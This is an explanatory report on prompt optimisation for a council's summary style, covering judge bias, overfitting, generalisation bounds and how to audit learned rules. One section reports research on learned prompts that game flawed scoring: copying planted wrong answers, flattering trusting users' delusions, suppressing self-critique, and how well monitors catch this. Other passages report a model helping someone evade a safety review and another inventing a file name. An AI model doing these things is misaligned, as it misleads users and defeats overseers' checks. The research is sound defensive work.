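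The council can also add a trap, which Wahi calls a canary, to the validation set, such as a library report paired with a playground summary. A draft based on the report should not match that summary, so a high score would suggest that the model had found the stored answers. This happened by accident in Wahi's tests, where models with access to files scored 100% on 47 contract cases, including one with an absurd reference answer, while the score without access was 68.1%. A canary can't detect a favoured phrase, and its score should not count toward a prompt's average.

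### Blind human comparison

Editors can compare drafts from two prompts without knowing which prompt produced them. This comes closest to measuring *J*, but it takes time, and small tests miss real differences. If an editor would prefer prompt A's drafts 70% of the time, A has only a 38% chance of winning at least eight of ten comparisons. If the editor compares drafts of 40 reports, A has about an 80% chance of winning at least 26, compared with about 4% if the prompts were equally good.

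Hiding the source is less effective with LLM judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, removing the models' names reduced the bias by only about 8%, presumably because the judges were responding to the answers themselves. Hiding the names is still sensible, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found that labels alone changed scores, even when they were false.

### Same-topic distractors

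A distractor is a text by another writer that a measure has to distinguish from the target writer's work. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes how to train an embedding with distractors on the same topic. Each example has two texts by one author from different conversations, and a third by someone else from the same conversation as one of them. The embedding has to rely on something other than topic to match the two texts by the same author.

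The council could use an outsider's summaries of the same reports, as in the test described earlier. This makes topical words less useful to the search but does not address a favoured phrase or copying. Training embeddings with similar distractors does not fully solve the problem either. *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for style embeddings, found that embeddings trained this way were the least affected by content but still had a lot of room for improvement.

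Another approach is to hide the content. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) uses a program that replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with part-of-speech labels, and keeps punctuation and function words. The program would also hide the difference between "slashed the budget" and "reduced the budget", which matters to the council. The study did not use the program with neural networks, because they rely on the words it removes.

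### Limits on edits

Wahi's program normally rejects any revision that makes more than two changes to the instructions or adds more than one example. An LLM reviewer also rejects additions that contain roughly ten or more consecutive words from a training case. These limits make it harder to fill a prompt with details from the training texts. However, they apply only to the prompt, so the task model can still copy in its drafts.

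A small edit can also have a large effect. Adding "members resolved" takes a single line, and many small edits can add up over a long search. Wahi's mathematical guarantee therefore limits the change in the model's behaviour, not the number of edits. If *g* is the overestimate *Ĵ* − *J*, *p*₀ is the seed prompt, *d* is the KL divergence from the original behaviour, and *W* is the width of the range that contains the judge's errors, then

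$$|g(p) - g(p_0)| \le W\sqrt{d/2}$$

When quality and scores both lie between 0 and 1, *W* is at most 2. Even a divergence of 0.02 then allows the overestimate to change by up to 0.2, more than the real gain from prompt A. The council may also be unable to measure *d* if it uses a model through an API.

Edit limits can also block useful changes, which may be why the minimal version of PrefPO had a lower pass rate than the standard one. Even a small revision that looks reasonable can lower the pass rate. In about 50 rounds of optimisation, Wahi's safeguards stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed the edit limits and the LLM reviewer, and the harm showed only when the program ran them. In one case, the pass rate fell from 88.9% to 33.3%.

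## Can reading the learned prompt reveal a wrong target?

An editor can read a learned prompt before anyone uses it. If the search has found a way to raise the judge's scores without improving the summaries, the prompt may describe it in plain English. Retraining the model could teach it the same trick, but would store it in billions of numbers that nobody can read. Biddulph and Carroll tested how much this readability helps by running GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring.

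### Three tasks with flawed scoring

In Hinted MMLU, the task model answers multiple-choice questions, half of which include a hint that points to a wrong answer. The hint might be the user's guess or an answer tag in a block of metadata. The program rewards the hinted answer if there is a hint, and the correct answer otherwise.

In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about delusional ideas, such as whether the new streetlights are watching them. Summaries of past conversations show whether each user trusts AI blindly or checks its advice. An LLM judge rewards the model for agreeing with trusting users but giving sceptical users a sensible and sympathetic answer.

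In Word Chain, the model connects two words through common phrases, as "rock and roll" and "roll the dice" connect "rock" to "dice". The user also asks for as many reasons as possible why each connection might be invalid. The judge sees this self-criticism when marking the chain, so an honest answer can lose marks. This task is the closest to the council's because the way the model presents its work affects the judge's marks.

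Biddulph and Carroll used Qwen3-30B-A3B as the task model and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus as the optimiser models. For comparison, they also trained the task model with reinforcement learning on the same scores. They used four measures.

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Proxy reward | The flawed score, from 0 to 1, that the search or the training maximises |
| True reward | A score from 0 to 1 for what the researchers actually wanted, such as the correct answer whatever the hint |
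| Hacking rate | How often the model uses the exploit when it has the chance |
| Monitor recall | Of the responses that use the exploit, the share for which an LLM judge finds it described in the learned prompt or, after reinforcement learning, in the model's written reasoning |

One learned prompt for Hinted MMLU tells the model to look for an answer tag in the metadata and copy the letter. The hacking rate was 98% and the proxy reward was 0.89. Since half the questions have hints, the model must have got about 80% of the others right:

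$$0.5 \times 0.98 + 0.5 \times 0.80 = 0.89$$

The hints are all wrong, so the first half of this sum adds nothing to the true reward, which was only 0.39.

### Prompts and written reasoning

In all three tasks, prompts that caused frequent hacking described the exploit more often than did the reasoning of trained models that hacked about as much. In Word Chain, when the optimiser model had instructions to look for exploits, recall was 0.93 for prompts that caused hacking more than 60% of the time and 0.01 for the trained models' reasoning. One of the learned prompts told the model to call each connection valid and never express doubt about its own answer.

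The researchers chose exploits that a model can use without reasoning, so a trained model has little need to mention them in its written reasoning. An optimiser model, however, can change the task model's behaviour only through the words of the prompt. For more complicated exploits, such as those in coding tasks, Biddulph and Carroll expect written reasoning to be about as revealing as prompts. Most stylistic exploits are probably simple, since a model can add a favoured word to a summary without reasoning first.

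The recall figures depend on the judge, GPT-5. Two people labelled 120 items. They agreed with the study's LLM judges 88% of the time and with each other 93% of the time. Claude Opus 5 disagreed with GPT-5 on 4.2% of the prompts and 18.0% of the reasoning. If Claude was right, recall for the trained models that hacked most in Targeted Sycophancy would be about 0.75, not 0.45. Prompts would still be easier to monitor, but by a smaller margin.

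A bigger concern is that three of the four versions of GEPA asked the optimiser model to find exploits. Biddulph and Carroll added this request because the optimiser models seemed reluctant to suggest any. The request may also have encouraged them to write exploits down more openly. Without it, recall was nearly the same in Hinted MMLU, but in each of the other tasks only one run produced prompts with a hacking rate above 60%. In Word Chain, those prompts had a recall of 0.32. The council would not ask its optimiser to cheat, so 0.32 is more relevant to it than 0.93, though one run is very little evidence.

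### Deleting the exploit

Biddulph and Carroll also had Gemini 3 Pro remove only the lines that caused hacking, which they call sanitising the prompt. The proxy reward fell, the true reward rose and the model hacked less. The table shows the averages for Word Chain, including those for a version in which Gemini received only a general definition of hacking.

| Prompt | True reward | Hacking rate |
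|---|---|---|
| As GEPA wrote it | 0.39 | 47% |
| Sanitised with a description of the exploit | 0.49 | 25% |
| Sanitised with a general definition | 0.41 | 43% |

With the general definition, Gemini let through instructions such as "Do NOT include critique". That instruction looks like a harmless formatting choice to anyone who doesn't know that every user asks for a critique. In the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one. Whoever checks the council's prompt should therefore have some reports and approved summaries available.

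Sanitising one Hinted MMLU prompt left only its instruction about the answer format. A sanitised prompt for Targeted Sycophancy kept more, including advice to recommend professional support, which earns true reward. But Biddulph and Carroll don't think that maximising their true reward would be good in practice, because a model shouldn't tell every user to talk to someone. Removing the known exploit from a prompt can therefore still leave rules that take advantage of a flaw in the true reward.

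### Shortening the prompt

Biddulph and Carroll also looked for instructions that don't affect the score. Gemini 3 Pro first divides a prompt into pieces, such as sentences and list items. In each of 20 rounds, it proposes five combinations of pieces to remove. The program scores the shortened prompts and keeps every version that no other version beats on both length and reward.

In all three tasks, this could more than halve the length of prompts without lowering monitor recall or losing more than 5% of the reward. One prompt for Word Chain shrank from 1,787 characters to 663, and its proxy reward rose from 0.63 to 0.65.

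*Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026), Biddulph's post about an earlier version of the study, includes a prompt that mixes style rules with an exploit. The style rules are to put key phrases in bold, avoid headings and sound deeply serious. The exploit is to decide whether to confirm a delusion by checking how trusting the user is. Shortening the prompt removed the rules about bold text and headings but kept the check on the user. The exploit became easier to see, but it was still there, so shortening is no substitute for sanitising. In the earlier council example, shortening would keep "members resolved", because removing it lowers the score.

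### What the prompt can leave out

A prompt can't reveal an exploit that the search hasn't found. In two of the three tasks, no prompt matched the proxy reward that reinforcement learning reached, though reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many runs of the task model as GEPA. In Word Chain, also showing the optimiser model responses from a trained model raised GEPA's final proxy reward by 0.18. If a prompt from one short search shows no exploit, that is therefore weak evidence that the judge has no exploitable flaws.

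The prompt also doesn't need to mention a fault that the task model already has. In an early version of Word Chain, the user asked for a critical assessment in less forceful terms, and the model rarely criticised itself whatever its prompt, so the optimiser didn't need to add a rule against self-criticism. Biddulph and Carroll expect prompts to mention an exploit only if the model would otherwise use it less often than is best for the score.

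This limit could matter a lot for style, but nobody has tested that. The council's task model already praises the committee's "commitment to road safety". If the judge scores such remarks highly, the search can keep them without adding a rule to the prompt, and an editor who reads the learned prompt will find nothing wrong.

In a few cases, a prompt caused hacking indirectly, usually because sanitising had removed the main description but left some related lines:

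- A prompt for Hinted MMLU described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". The model then copied answers from the script more often.
- A prompt for Targeted Sycophancy told the model to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", and the model supported users' delusions with pseudoscience.
- Some prompts for the early version of Word Chain banned weak connections but also required exactly three words. When the model couldn't do both, it typically used a weak connection and didn't admit it.

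Biddulph and Carroll don't consider these cases a major obstacle, because a careful reader would probably notice the odd instructions. That seems right for a prompt about answering questions. But readers expect a style prompt to contain instructions about tone and vocabulary, so they would be much less likely to notice a harmful one.

The study used only one task model. Biddulph and Carroll expect other models to behave similarly because the tasks are easy for a model that knows the exploit, but even the one they tested didn't always follow its prompt. In Hinted MMLU, 30 of the 56 prompts that rarely caused hacking still described the exploit. Most of these told the model to repeat an answer from earlier in the conversation, but the user told it not to rely on that answer. In a test of one such prompt, removing the user's instruction raised the average proxy reward from 0.69 to 0.87.

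### Readable rules can have unexpected effects

An editor may understand a rule's wording and still be wrong about its effect. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for surprising behaviour in models and traced it to parts of the prompt. Their program generates 30 responses to a prompt, changes one thing in it, generates 30 more and compares how often the behaviour occurs in each set.

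In one case, a model helped an employee secretly avoid a safety review. The program traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold", which most people would read as advice about tone. In another, a model invented a file name because its prompt required it to respond with "NO other text". Without that rule, it reported that the file was missing.

Karvonen and colleagues picked these examples by hand from behaviour that their program had flagged as unexpected, so the examples don't show how often an ordinary instruction has a strange effect. They do show that an instruction that seems to concern only tone or format can change what the model does or reports. The researchers also tested three tools that read a model's internal activations, and none helped another model predict the effects of changing a prompt. They note that some effects may be impossible to predict without running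 the changed prompt.

Prompt optimisers also add sensible-sounding instructions that may do harm. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, analysed 2,095 pairs of successive prompts from an optimiser. On mathematics problems, the change in accuracy was about 10 points worse for revisions that added phrases such as "make sure to" than for other revisions. On logic problems, it was about 8 points worse for revisions that asked for brevity or simplicity.

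These are correlations, and an optimiser may be more likely to add such phrases when a prompt is already doing badly. Revisions often change several things at once, and most of the effect in mathematics came from one dataset. None of the tasks involved style, where a request for brevity might be right. Still, the results are a good reason not to approve a rule just because it sounds like good advice.

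The score may not reveal a rule's effect either. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025), some prompts changed which evidence a model selected for a claim without making its final verdict more accurate. A rule in the council's prompt could similarly change which facts the summaries include without changing the judge's score.

### Which style rules should an editor suspect?

A learned rule such as "Use the word 'robust' in each summary" is easy to spot, because the approved summaries don't follow it and no editor would ask for it. The fixed preamble described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* would be similarly obvious. It is much harder to spot a rule that sounds like ordinary writing advice but raises the score only because of the judge's biases.

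Research on automatic judges suggests that rules asking for more explanation, a more authoritative tone or greater certainty deserve extra attention. *RewardExplainer* (2026) studies reward models, which give a response a single score and are often used in training. The possible exploits it identifies include redundant elaboration and polished or prestigious language. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites a finding that LLM judges penalise expressions of uncertainty while people do not.

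An editor's preferences are an imperfect check. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites research finding that fake references and rich formatting sway both human and LLM judges. The approved summaries are useful because they show what the office does in practice, regardless of what impresses an editor on a given day.

### An audit of a learned prompt

Suppose the search gives the council a prompt with six rules and a validation score of 0.74. The office should first put each rule on its own line. In *Promptimizer* (2025), a test of a tool for filtering online content, participants found structured prompts easier to interpret than automatically written ones after several revisions, and one complained about a "huge block of text".

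For each rule, the editors count how many of the 20 training summaries follow it. They also remove each rule in turn, as in the earlier test, and read the new drafts next to the old ones. All the results in the table are invented.

| Rule | Approved summaries that follow it | Change in score without it | Change in the drafts without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open with the decision: who decided what, and from when. | 20 of 20 | −0.12 | Introductions return | Keep |
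| Use the word "robust" in each summary. | 0 of 20 | −0.08 | Only the word disappears | Delete |
| Explain why the decision matters to residents. | 2 of 20 | −0.05 | Closing remarks about safety disappear | Delete |
| Use precise, authoritative language. | 20 of 20 | −0.06 | "Formally resolved to approve" becomes "approved" | Test with editors |
| State outcomes firmly, without "may" or "could". | 16 of 20 | −0.03 | "Officers will extend the trial" becomes "Officers may extend the trial" | Rewrite |
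| Write one paragraph and add nothing else. | 20 of 20 | 0.00 | The model adds a note when a report gives no cost | Rewrite |

A rule's effect on the score doesn't show whether the rule is good. Removing "robust" lowers the score more than removing the rule about certainty does, and removing the first rule lowers it most.

Counting the approved summaries that follow each rule works well for the second and third rules. Only two of the approved summaries explain why a decision matters, although doing so sounds helpful. In the drafts, these explanations lead to the kind of comment the council wanted to avoid.

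The fourth rule passes the count because the approved summaries are precise and arguably authoritative. The problem is how the task model applies it. The editors could compare drafts written with and without the rule for the 30 training and validation reports, not knowing which is which. If they prefer the drafts without it for at least 21 of the 30 reports, the office should delete it. That result would occur only about 2% of the time if the rule made no difference to quality.

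The fifth rule makes the model present a possible outcome as certain. Sixteen approved summaries avoid "may" and "could", but perhaps only because those decisions were final. The editors could replace the rule with "Use 'may' only where the report leaves the outcome open." The last rule matches the house style, but it also stops the model from pointing out missing information, much like the "NO other text" rule. A better version would add "If the report gives no cost, write 'Cost not stated'."

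Repeating the search can help test doubtful rules. A reader of Biddulph's post suggested running GEPA several times with different random seeds to see how much the results agree. If "Use precise, authoritative language" appears in only one of five runs, it may be an accident of the texts used in that run. If it appears in all five, it may still reflect a consistent bias in the judge, so the office should also try a judge from another model family.

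After making these changes, the office should retest the whole prompt, since rules can affect one another. The judge's score will probably be lower than 0.74, but the office should still use the revised prompt if the editors prefer the new drafts in a blind comparison.

The audit should also look for missing rules. The editors can list the remaining differences between the drafts and the approved summaries, then check the search's records for rejected prompts that addressed them. If, for example, the optimiser proposed "Do not comment on the importance of the decision" but the program discarded it because the score fell, the editors should test that rule themselves.

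## When do the gains hold on texts, writers and models the search never saw?

An editor can't tell whether a learned prompt will work on next year's reports just by checking its rules. The search kept the prompt because it scored well on a few texts. Part of that score may be luck, and some rules may suit only the kinds of report the office used in the search.

### How luck favours the winner

Suppose the council has 24 validation reports, and a judge compares each new prompt's drafts with the seed prompt's. The search tries 20 prompts. None of them is better than the seed, so each has a true win rate of 50%. The standard error of a win rate *q* measured on *n* reports is

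$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{24}} \approx 0.10$$

so a measured win rate is typically about 10 points too high or too low. The search keeps the highest of the 20. If the errors are independent, the highest is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value:

$$0.50 + 1.87 \times 0.102 \approx 0.69$$

The chosen prompt therefore seems to beat the seed on 69% of reports, which makes it look 19 points better than it is. With the council's actual 10 validation reports, the exaggeration would be about 29 points. With 100 reports, it would still be about nine points.

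All the prompts are tested on the same reports, and many prompts are revisions of one another, so they tend to win and lose on the same reports. Their errors are therefore correlated. If *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two prompts, the exaggeration is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). A correlation of 0.5 would reduce it from 19 points to about 13.

Scoring every prompt on the same 24 reports removes only part of the error. If those reports happen to suit all the new prompts, each will look better against the seed than it would on other reports, and comparing the new prompts with one another won't show this.

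Usually some prompts really are better, so the winner is probably an improvement, but a smaller one than it seems. Suppose true win rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of five points, while the standard error is 10. On average, the share of a prompt's lead that is real is

$$\frac{0.05^2}{0.05^2 + 0.10^2} = 0.2$$

so a prompt that wins on 70% of the validation reports would win on about 54% of new ones.

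Trying more prompts can therefore make the results worse if the program can't identify the best one. When Liu and colleagues gave ESPO more varied candidates without its resampling step, accuracy fell by 1.2 points. A drop that small could be chance, but it is in the expected direction.

### A research agent on 500 unseen tasks

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. Their agent answers questions by searching a collection of news articles and writing a report with citations. They used GEPA to improve its two prompts, with 24 tasks for training, 24 for validation and an unusually large 500 for testing. No topic appeared in more than one set. The score, from 0 to 1, depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the cited pages supported the claims.

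On the validation tasks, the best prompts raised the score from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On the test tasks, they raised it from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107). The prompts still improved the score on the test tasks, but by less than half as much as on the validation tasks. Two more searches with different random seeds gave broadly similar results.

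| Search | Gain on 24 validation tasks | Gain on 500 test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

Luck could explain most of the gap in the first search. The change in score varied between tasks with a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the mean change over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065. GEPA produced six revisions in that search. Even if none was really better than the seed, the best of them would look about 0.08 better by chance. The seed prompts also scored 0.03 lower on the validation tasks than on the test tasks, which left more room for an apparent gain.

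There is no sign that memorised answers helped, even though almost half the words in the winning prompts were in sections that listed training questions with their answers. When Lumer and colleagues ran the prompts on the 24 training questions, the gain was only 0.090, close to the gain on the test tasks. On new questions about the training topics, the gain was 0.071 where the prompt contained answers about the topic and 0.154 where it did not, though each group had only 48 questions.

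They may have been useless because the agent already answered about 92% of the training questions correctly, and most of the remaining score depended on citations. The council can't assume they would be useless to it, because many measures of style give higher scores for shared phrases, so copying a phrase into its prompt could raise the score directly.

The useful rules were simple, such as putting the answer first, giving each claim its own citation and checking that the cited page supports it. Lumer and colleagues deleted the memorised material from the winning prompts and tested the rest on 100 tasks. This version kept 57% of the gain, though the margin of error included no gain. They call it hand-written, but its rules came from the search, so the test doesn't show that a person would have thought of them.

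The winning prompts improved the score on 287 test tasks and lowered it on 147. Some of the largest losses came from the rule to put the answer first, which sometimes led the agent to commit to a wrong answer where it had previously hedged. The rule "Open with the decision" could cause the same problem at the council when a committee has only discussed a proposal.

The kind of feedback also affected whether the gains lasted. The prompts gained 0.075 on 120 unseen tasks when the optimiser model received separate comments on broken links, irrelevant sources and unsupported claims, but lost 0.021 when it received one overall number. Scoring every output three times did not increase the gain.

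Each of these results is the average of only two searches, so the small differences are unreliable. The large difference suggests that the council's judge should comment separately on structure, tone and length. However, detailed feedback from the start did worse than simple scores on one task in *Adaptive Text Anonymization*, so the council should test both kinds of feedback.

### What small validation sets hide

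*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) used a similar search on the prompts for a panel of three AI judges that decide whether evidence supports a claim. Two of the resulting sets of prompts tied, with 16 of 24 development examples right. On 120 new examples, one set scored 59.2% and the other 50.8%. The starting prompts scored 53.3%, so picking between the tied sets at random could have made the panel worse.

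Even the better result is uncertain. Ji tested seven alternatives, and the best of seven benefits from luck, as the best of 20 does. The best alternative's gain over the starting prompts had a *p*-value of 0.016 on its own, but 0.11 after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the *p*-value by the number of comparisons. A second test on 120 examples showed a gain of five points, which makes the result more believable. But accuracy with the starting prompts alone varied by about 3.3 points between runs.

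A prompt's score during the search also only weakly predicts its score on new examples. In a test of BudgetAPO, Liu and colleagues took about a dozen prompts from each of 35 searches and ranked them by search score and by score on new examples. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.20, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

This probably understates how informative search scores are. The comparison mostly included prompts that had already scored well, and it used only 40 new examples per prompt, so noise affected both rankings. The selected prompt still beat the average candidate by a median of 1.7 points and the seed prompt by 2.4, so the search was useful even though the exact order of the leading prompts meant little.

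*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) reports a milder loss across several benchmarks. In the 17 searches that returned a new prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation examples and 5.2 on the test examples. The tests were small, with one search each, so individual results could easily have differed.

Average scores also hid many changes. In a test of whether statements count as hearsay in court, a learned prompt for GPT-4o-mini corrected eight of the 49 answers and made nine others wrong, so 17 answers changed but the number correct fell by only one. For comparison, running an unchanged prompt twice on another benchmark changed one result in 42. The council should therefore look at individual summaries as well as the average, because a prompt could improve summaries of planning decisions while making those of budget reports worse.

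### What happens when test texts leak

The hearsay task also shows why the test texts must stay out of the search. In a separate run by Mitra and Mahmud, accuracy on 64 test items rose from 68.8% to 73.4% when the optimiser model had not seen them. It rose to 95.3% when the optimiser model received the same items as feedback.

This is only one run, but the difference is 14 items, too many to dismiss as noise. The research agent gained much less from seeing the questions in advance, probably because its score depended mostly on citations. In the hearsay task, a rule that fits a few awkward cases changes the score directly.

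Leaks at the council could be less obvious. If two committees discuss the same speed limit, nearly identical summaries could end up in the training and test sets. An editor might also read the test summaries, notice a habit the prompt doesn't cover and add a rule for it. The rule may well be good, but the editor can no longer use those summaries to test how the prompt does on unseen texts.

### What can mathematics guarantee?

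Generalisation bounds put a limit on how much worse a prompt's error can be on new texts than on those used in the search. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, released in October 2025, apply a type of bound known as PAC-Bayes to prompts. In a standard version, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

$$R(p) \le \hat{R}(p) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(p)} + \ln\frac{m}{\delta}}{2m}}$$

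Here *R̂*(*p*) is the prompt's average error on *m* texts, *R*(*p*) is its average error on all texts of the same kind, and *P*(*p*) is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's wording. If *δ* is 0.1, the guarantee holds with 90% confidence.

The second term is a penalty for searching. It is small for short, natural prompts, to which a language model assigns high probability, and large for long prompts full of odd details. Only a few prompts can have high probability, because the probabilities of all possible prompts can't add up to more than 1, so a search has little chance of finding one that fits the texts by accident. An accidental fit is much easier to find among low-probability prompts because there are vastly more of them.

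The guarantee has three main assumptions:

- The texts are independent of one another and come from the same source as future texts.
- Nobody used those texts to choose the probabilities. Madras and colleagues allow a separate part of the data for this purpose.
- The errors have a limited range, such as 0 to 1. Otherwise one disastrous draft could outweigh all the others.

They tested a tighter version of the bound with prompts that detect hate speech in online comments, using at most a few hundred examples. Their strongest guarantee was an error below 46.8%, for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", whose measured test error was 11.2%. The guarantee is barely better than the 50% error expected from random guessing, although many earlier bounds for neural networks exceed 100% and so guarantee nothing.

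A longer prompt, which the search had chosen for accuracy alone, had a lower training error than the short one (8.7% against 13.1%) but a higher test error (14.1% against 11.2%). This suggests overfitting, but the margins of error overlap, so it could also be chance.

The standard formula is of little use to the council. Suppose a short prompt has a natural log-probability of −17 under a language model, about the same as the hate-speech prompt. With 20 training reports, the penalty is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a prompt with six rules had a log-probability of −150, the office would need about 8,000 reports to reduce the penalty to 0.1.

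The bound is still a reason to prefer the shorter, more natural prompt when two prompts score equally. But it applies only to the score, so it can't detect reward hacking, and it guarantees nothing when the kind of report changes.

### Prompts that grow long and narrow

A change in the kind of text is called distribution shift. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, May 2026) argues that prompt optimisers handle it badly because they keep adding rules to fix individual mistakes. For example, an optimiser working on counting puzzles might add "When the input mentions tomatoes, count them as vegetables, not fruits." This fixes one training example but doesn't help with most puzzles. It would be more useful to add a rule that helps with all of them, such as listing every item before counting.

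Fu and colleagues measure the problem as length times narrowness:

$$I(p) = L(p) \times \big(1 - \bar{s}(p)\big)$$

where *L*(*p*) is the number of tokens in the prompt and *s̄*(*p*) is the average scope of its rules. A rule's scope is 1 if it is fully relevant to every input and 0 if it is relevant to none. A council prompt with 100 tokens and an average scope of 0.9 would score 10. If the search added narrow rules until the prompt had 300 tokens and an average scope of 0.4, it would score 180.

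The formula's drawback for house style is that rules worth keeping and rules worth deleting can both have a low scope. "If residents objected, say how many" has a low scope because it applies to only some reports, but it could be one of the council's firmest habits. "Give the new speed limit" also has a low scope, and the council should delete it. To tell them apart, an editor has to ask whether each rule would be right for every future report that meets its condition.

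In practice, TextReg doesn't calculate *I*(*p*), because scope is hard to measure. It adds three steps to a search like TextGrad's.

1. **Filter the feedback.** A language model discards advice that seems to fit only the current examples. It also keeps a list of earlier rules and how often each has come up, and is more willing to accept advice that recurs.
2. **Check the last edit.** The program checks whether the prompt grew by more than 20%, and a language model judges whether the rules became narrower. If so, the model suggests rules to merge, shorten or generalise.
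3. **Rewrite the prompt.** The optimiser model follows both kinds of advice. If they conflict, fixing the task comes first.

### How well TextReg handles harder puzzles

The searches used puzzles with three objects, and the tests used versions with five or seven. In one kind of puzzle, the model has to work out the order of the objects, and in the other, who has which object after a series of swaps. The model that ran the prompts during the search was not one of the four used in the tests, so the task and the model changed together.

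The largest gain over TextGrad was 11.8 points, for one model on the five-object ordering puzzles. The table gives the average accuracy of all four models. The plain prompt only asks the model to think step by step. In the third column, TextGrad gets roughly as many calls to the optimiser model as TextReg uses.

| Puzzle | Plain prompt | TextGrad | TextGrad, equal calls | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
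| Ordering, five objects | 55.2 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 56.9 |
| Ordering, seven objects | 49.3 | 46.1 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Swaps, five objects | 56.5 | 59.4 | 63.0 | 68.4 |
| Swaps, seven objects | 52.0 | 57.7 | 63.6 | 64.1 |

TextReg's average lead over TextGrad falls from about seven points to about two when both have similar budgets. On the ordering puzzles, TextGrad's standard version did worse than the plain, unoptimised prompt, which accounts for much of TextReg's lead there. For one of the four models, TextReg's prompts also did worse than the plain prompt on two sets of arithmetic problems.

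On new three-object puzzles, TextGrad scored higher than TextReg by 0.7 points for ordering and 3.8 for swaps. An office that tested its prompts only on familiar material could therefore choose a prompt that does worse on unfamiliar material.

Prompt length explains only part of the difference. In a test with two of the models, TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 to 351 tokens, while accuracy on the seven-object puzzles fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's prompts grew to 160 tokens and scored 47.0%. Another optimiser, REVOLVE, produced shorter prompts, at 131 tokens, but they scored only 43.9%. Limiting length would therefore not be enough, because a short prompt can still contain the wrong rules.

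The council couldn't use TextReg unchanged, because its filter also discards feedback that "only concerns tone, formatting, or presentation" and doesn't affect whether an answer is correct. That could remove most of the council's rules, including "Open with the decision". The office would have to change the filter so that it treats matching the style as the task but still rejects advice that fits only one report. Nobody appears to have tested this change.

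One small experiment used a task a little closer to ordinary writing, which was to write a sentence using a given set of words. GPT-4o judged whether the sentence was fluent and complete. TextReg scored 88%, the seed prompt 87% and TextGrad 83%. TextReg's one-point gain over the seed prompt means little, and the task did not involve matching a writer's style.

### New topics and kinds of writing

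There is much less evidence about style. Nobody appears to have learned style rules on one set of topics and then tested them on a separate set. The imitations of Amazon reviewers did involve new topics, but the models worked from sample reviews instead of learned rules.

A change of genre is probably riskier than a change of topic. In the CIPHER experiments, summaries needed more editing when one learned preference was applied to every kind of document than when nothing was learned. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern on other tasks when they took prompts that BudgetAPO had written for five benchmarks and tried each one on the other four. The prompts raised scores by an average of 7.1 points on their own benchmarks and lowered them by 0.3 on the others.

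The exceptions were two benchmarks that both test whether a model follows precise instructions about its output. Prompts optimised for one raised scores on the other by 12 to 19 points. By analogy, the council's prompt might work for summaries of licensing hearings, which also end in decisions. It would probably do worse on a notice about a public consultation, which has no decision to open with.

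### New writers

Rules learned from one person probably won't suit another. For example, each of Shashidhar and colleagues' Enron models generally matched its own employee best. A new writer normally needs a new search, or at least new samples.

A general method may still transfer. For instance, Kim and Jurgens's decoder learned from machine-written texts and then produced useful instructions for imitating human-written ones. This is evidence that the decoder can describe unfamiliar writers, but it doesn't show that instructions for imitating one writer work for another.

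A house style is different because it should be the same whoever writes the summary. If one editor wrote all 20 training summaries, the search can't separate the council's habits from that editor's. It might learn to avoid semicolons only because that editor dislikes them. No study appears to have tested whether a house style learned from some of an organisation's writers also fits the others' writing.

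### A different task model

The puzzle experiments show that a prompt developed using one model can help another, but can also lower its score. On five-object ordering puzzles, Phi-3.5-Mini scored 57.0% with the plain prompt and 46.1% with a prompt TextGrad had developed using a different model.

Mitra and Mahmud also moved a prompt for competition mathematics from GPT-4.1 Mini to GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini solved two of 30 problems with it and five with the seed prompt. This is weak evidence about transfer, since the prompt had not helped GPT-4.1 Mini on the test either.

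Nobody appears to have tested whether learned style rules still work when the task model changes. There is good reason to doubt it, because many of these rules correct one model's habits. Suppose the current model writes 30-word sentences and the search adds "Use much shorter sentences". A newer model that already averages 14 words per sentence might respond with fragments. "Aim for about 12 words per sentence" would be safer because it describes the council's style instead of the old model's fault. A rule against a word the new model never uses would only make the prompt longer.

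### Real people

Most experiments on learning style from edits use simulated users, which may make the task look easier than it is. A simulated user has a fixed list of preferences and normally applies it to every draft, while a real editor may be tired, change their mind or accept a draft that is just good enough.

Gröner and Chiou's June 2026 comparison of real and simulated users suggested that real people may edit less even when drafts have not improved. If the council's editors make half as many changes after three months, the drafts may be better, or the editors may have stopped trying. Nobody appears to have studied an office using a learned style prompt over months of ordinary work, so the council would have to collect this evidence itself.

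### A test protocol for the council

Shuffling the 40 summaries, as described at the start, tests the prompt only on familiar kinds of report. To test it on new topics, the office should first choose the test topics, as Lumer and colleagues did, and then keep all the summaries on each topic in the same set. The table shows one possible split.

| Set | Topics | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Transport, libraries, parks, housing | 20 |
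| Validation | Planning, schools | 10 |
| Test | Licensing, finance | 10 |

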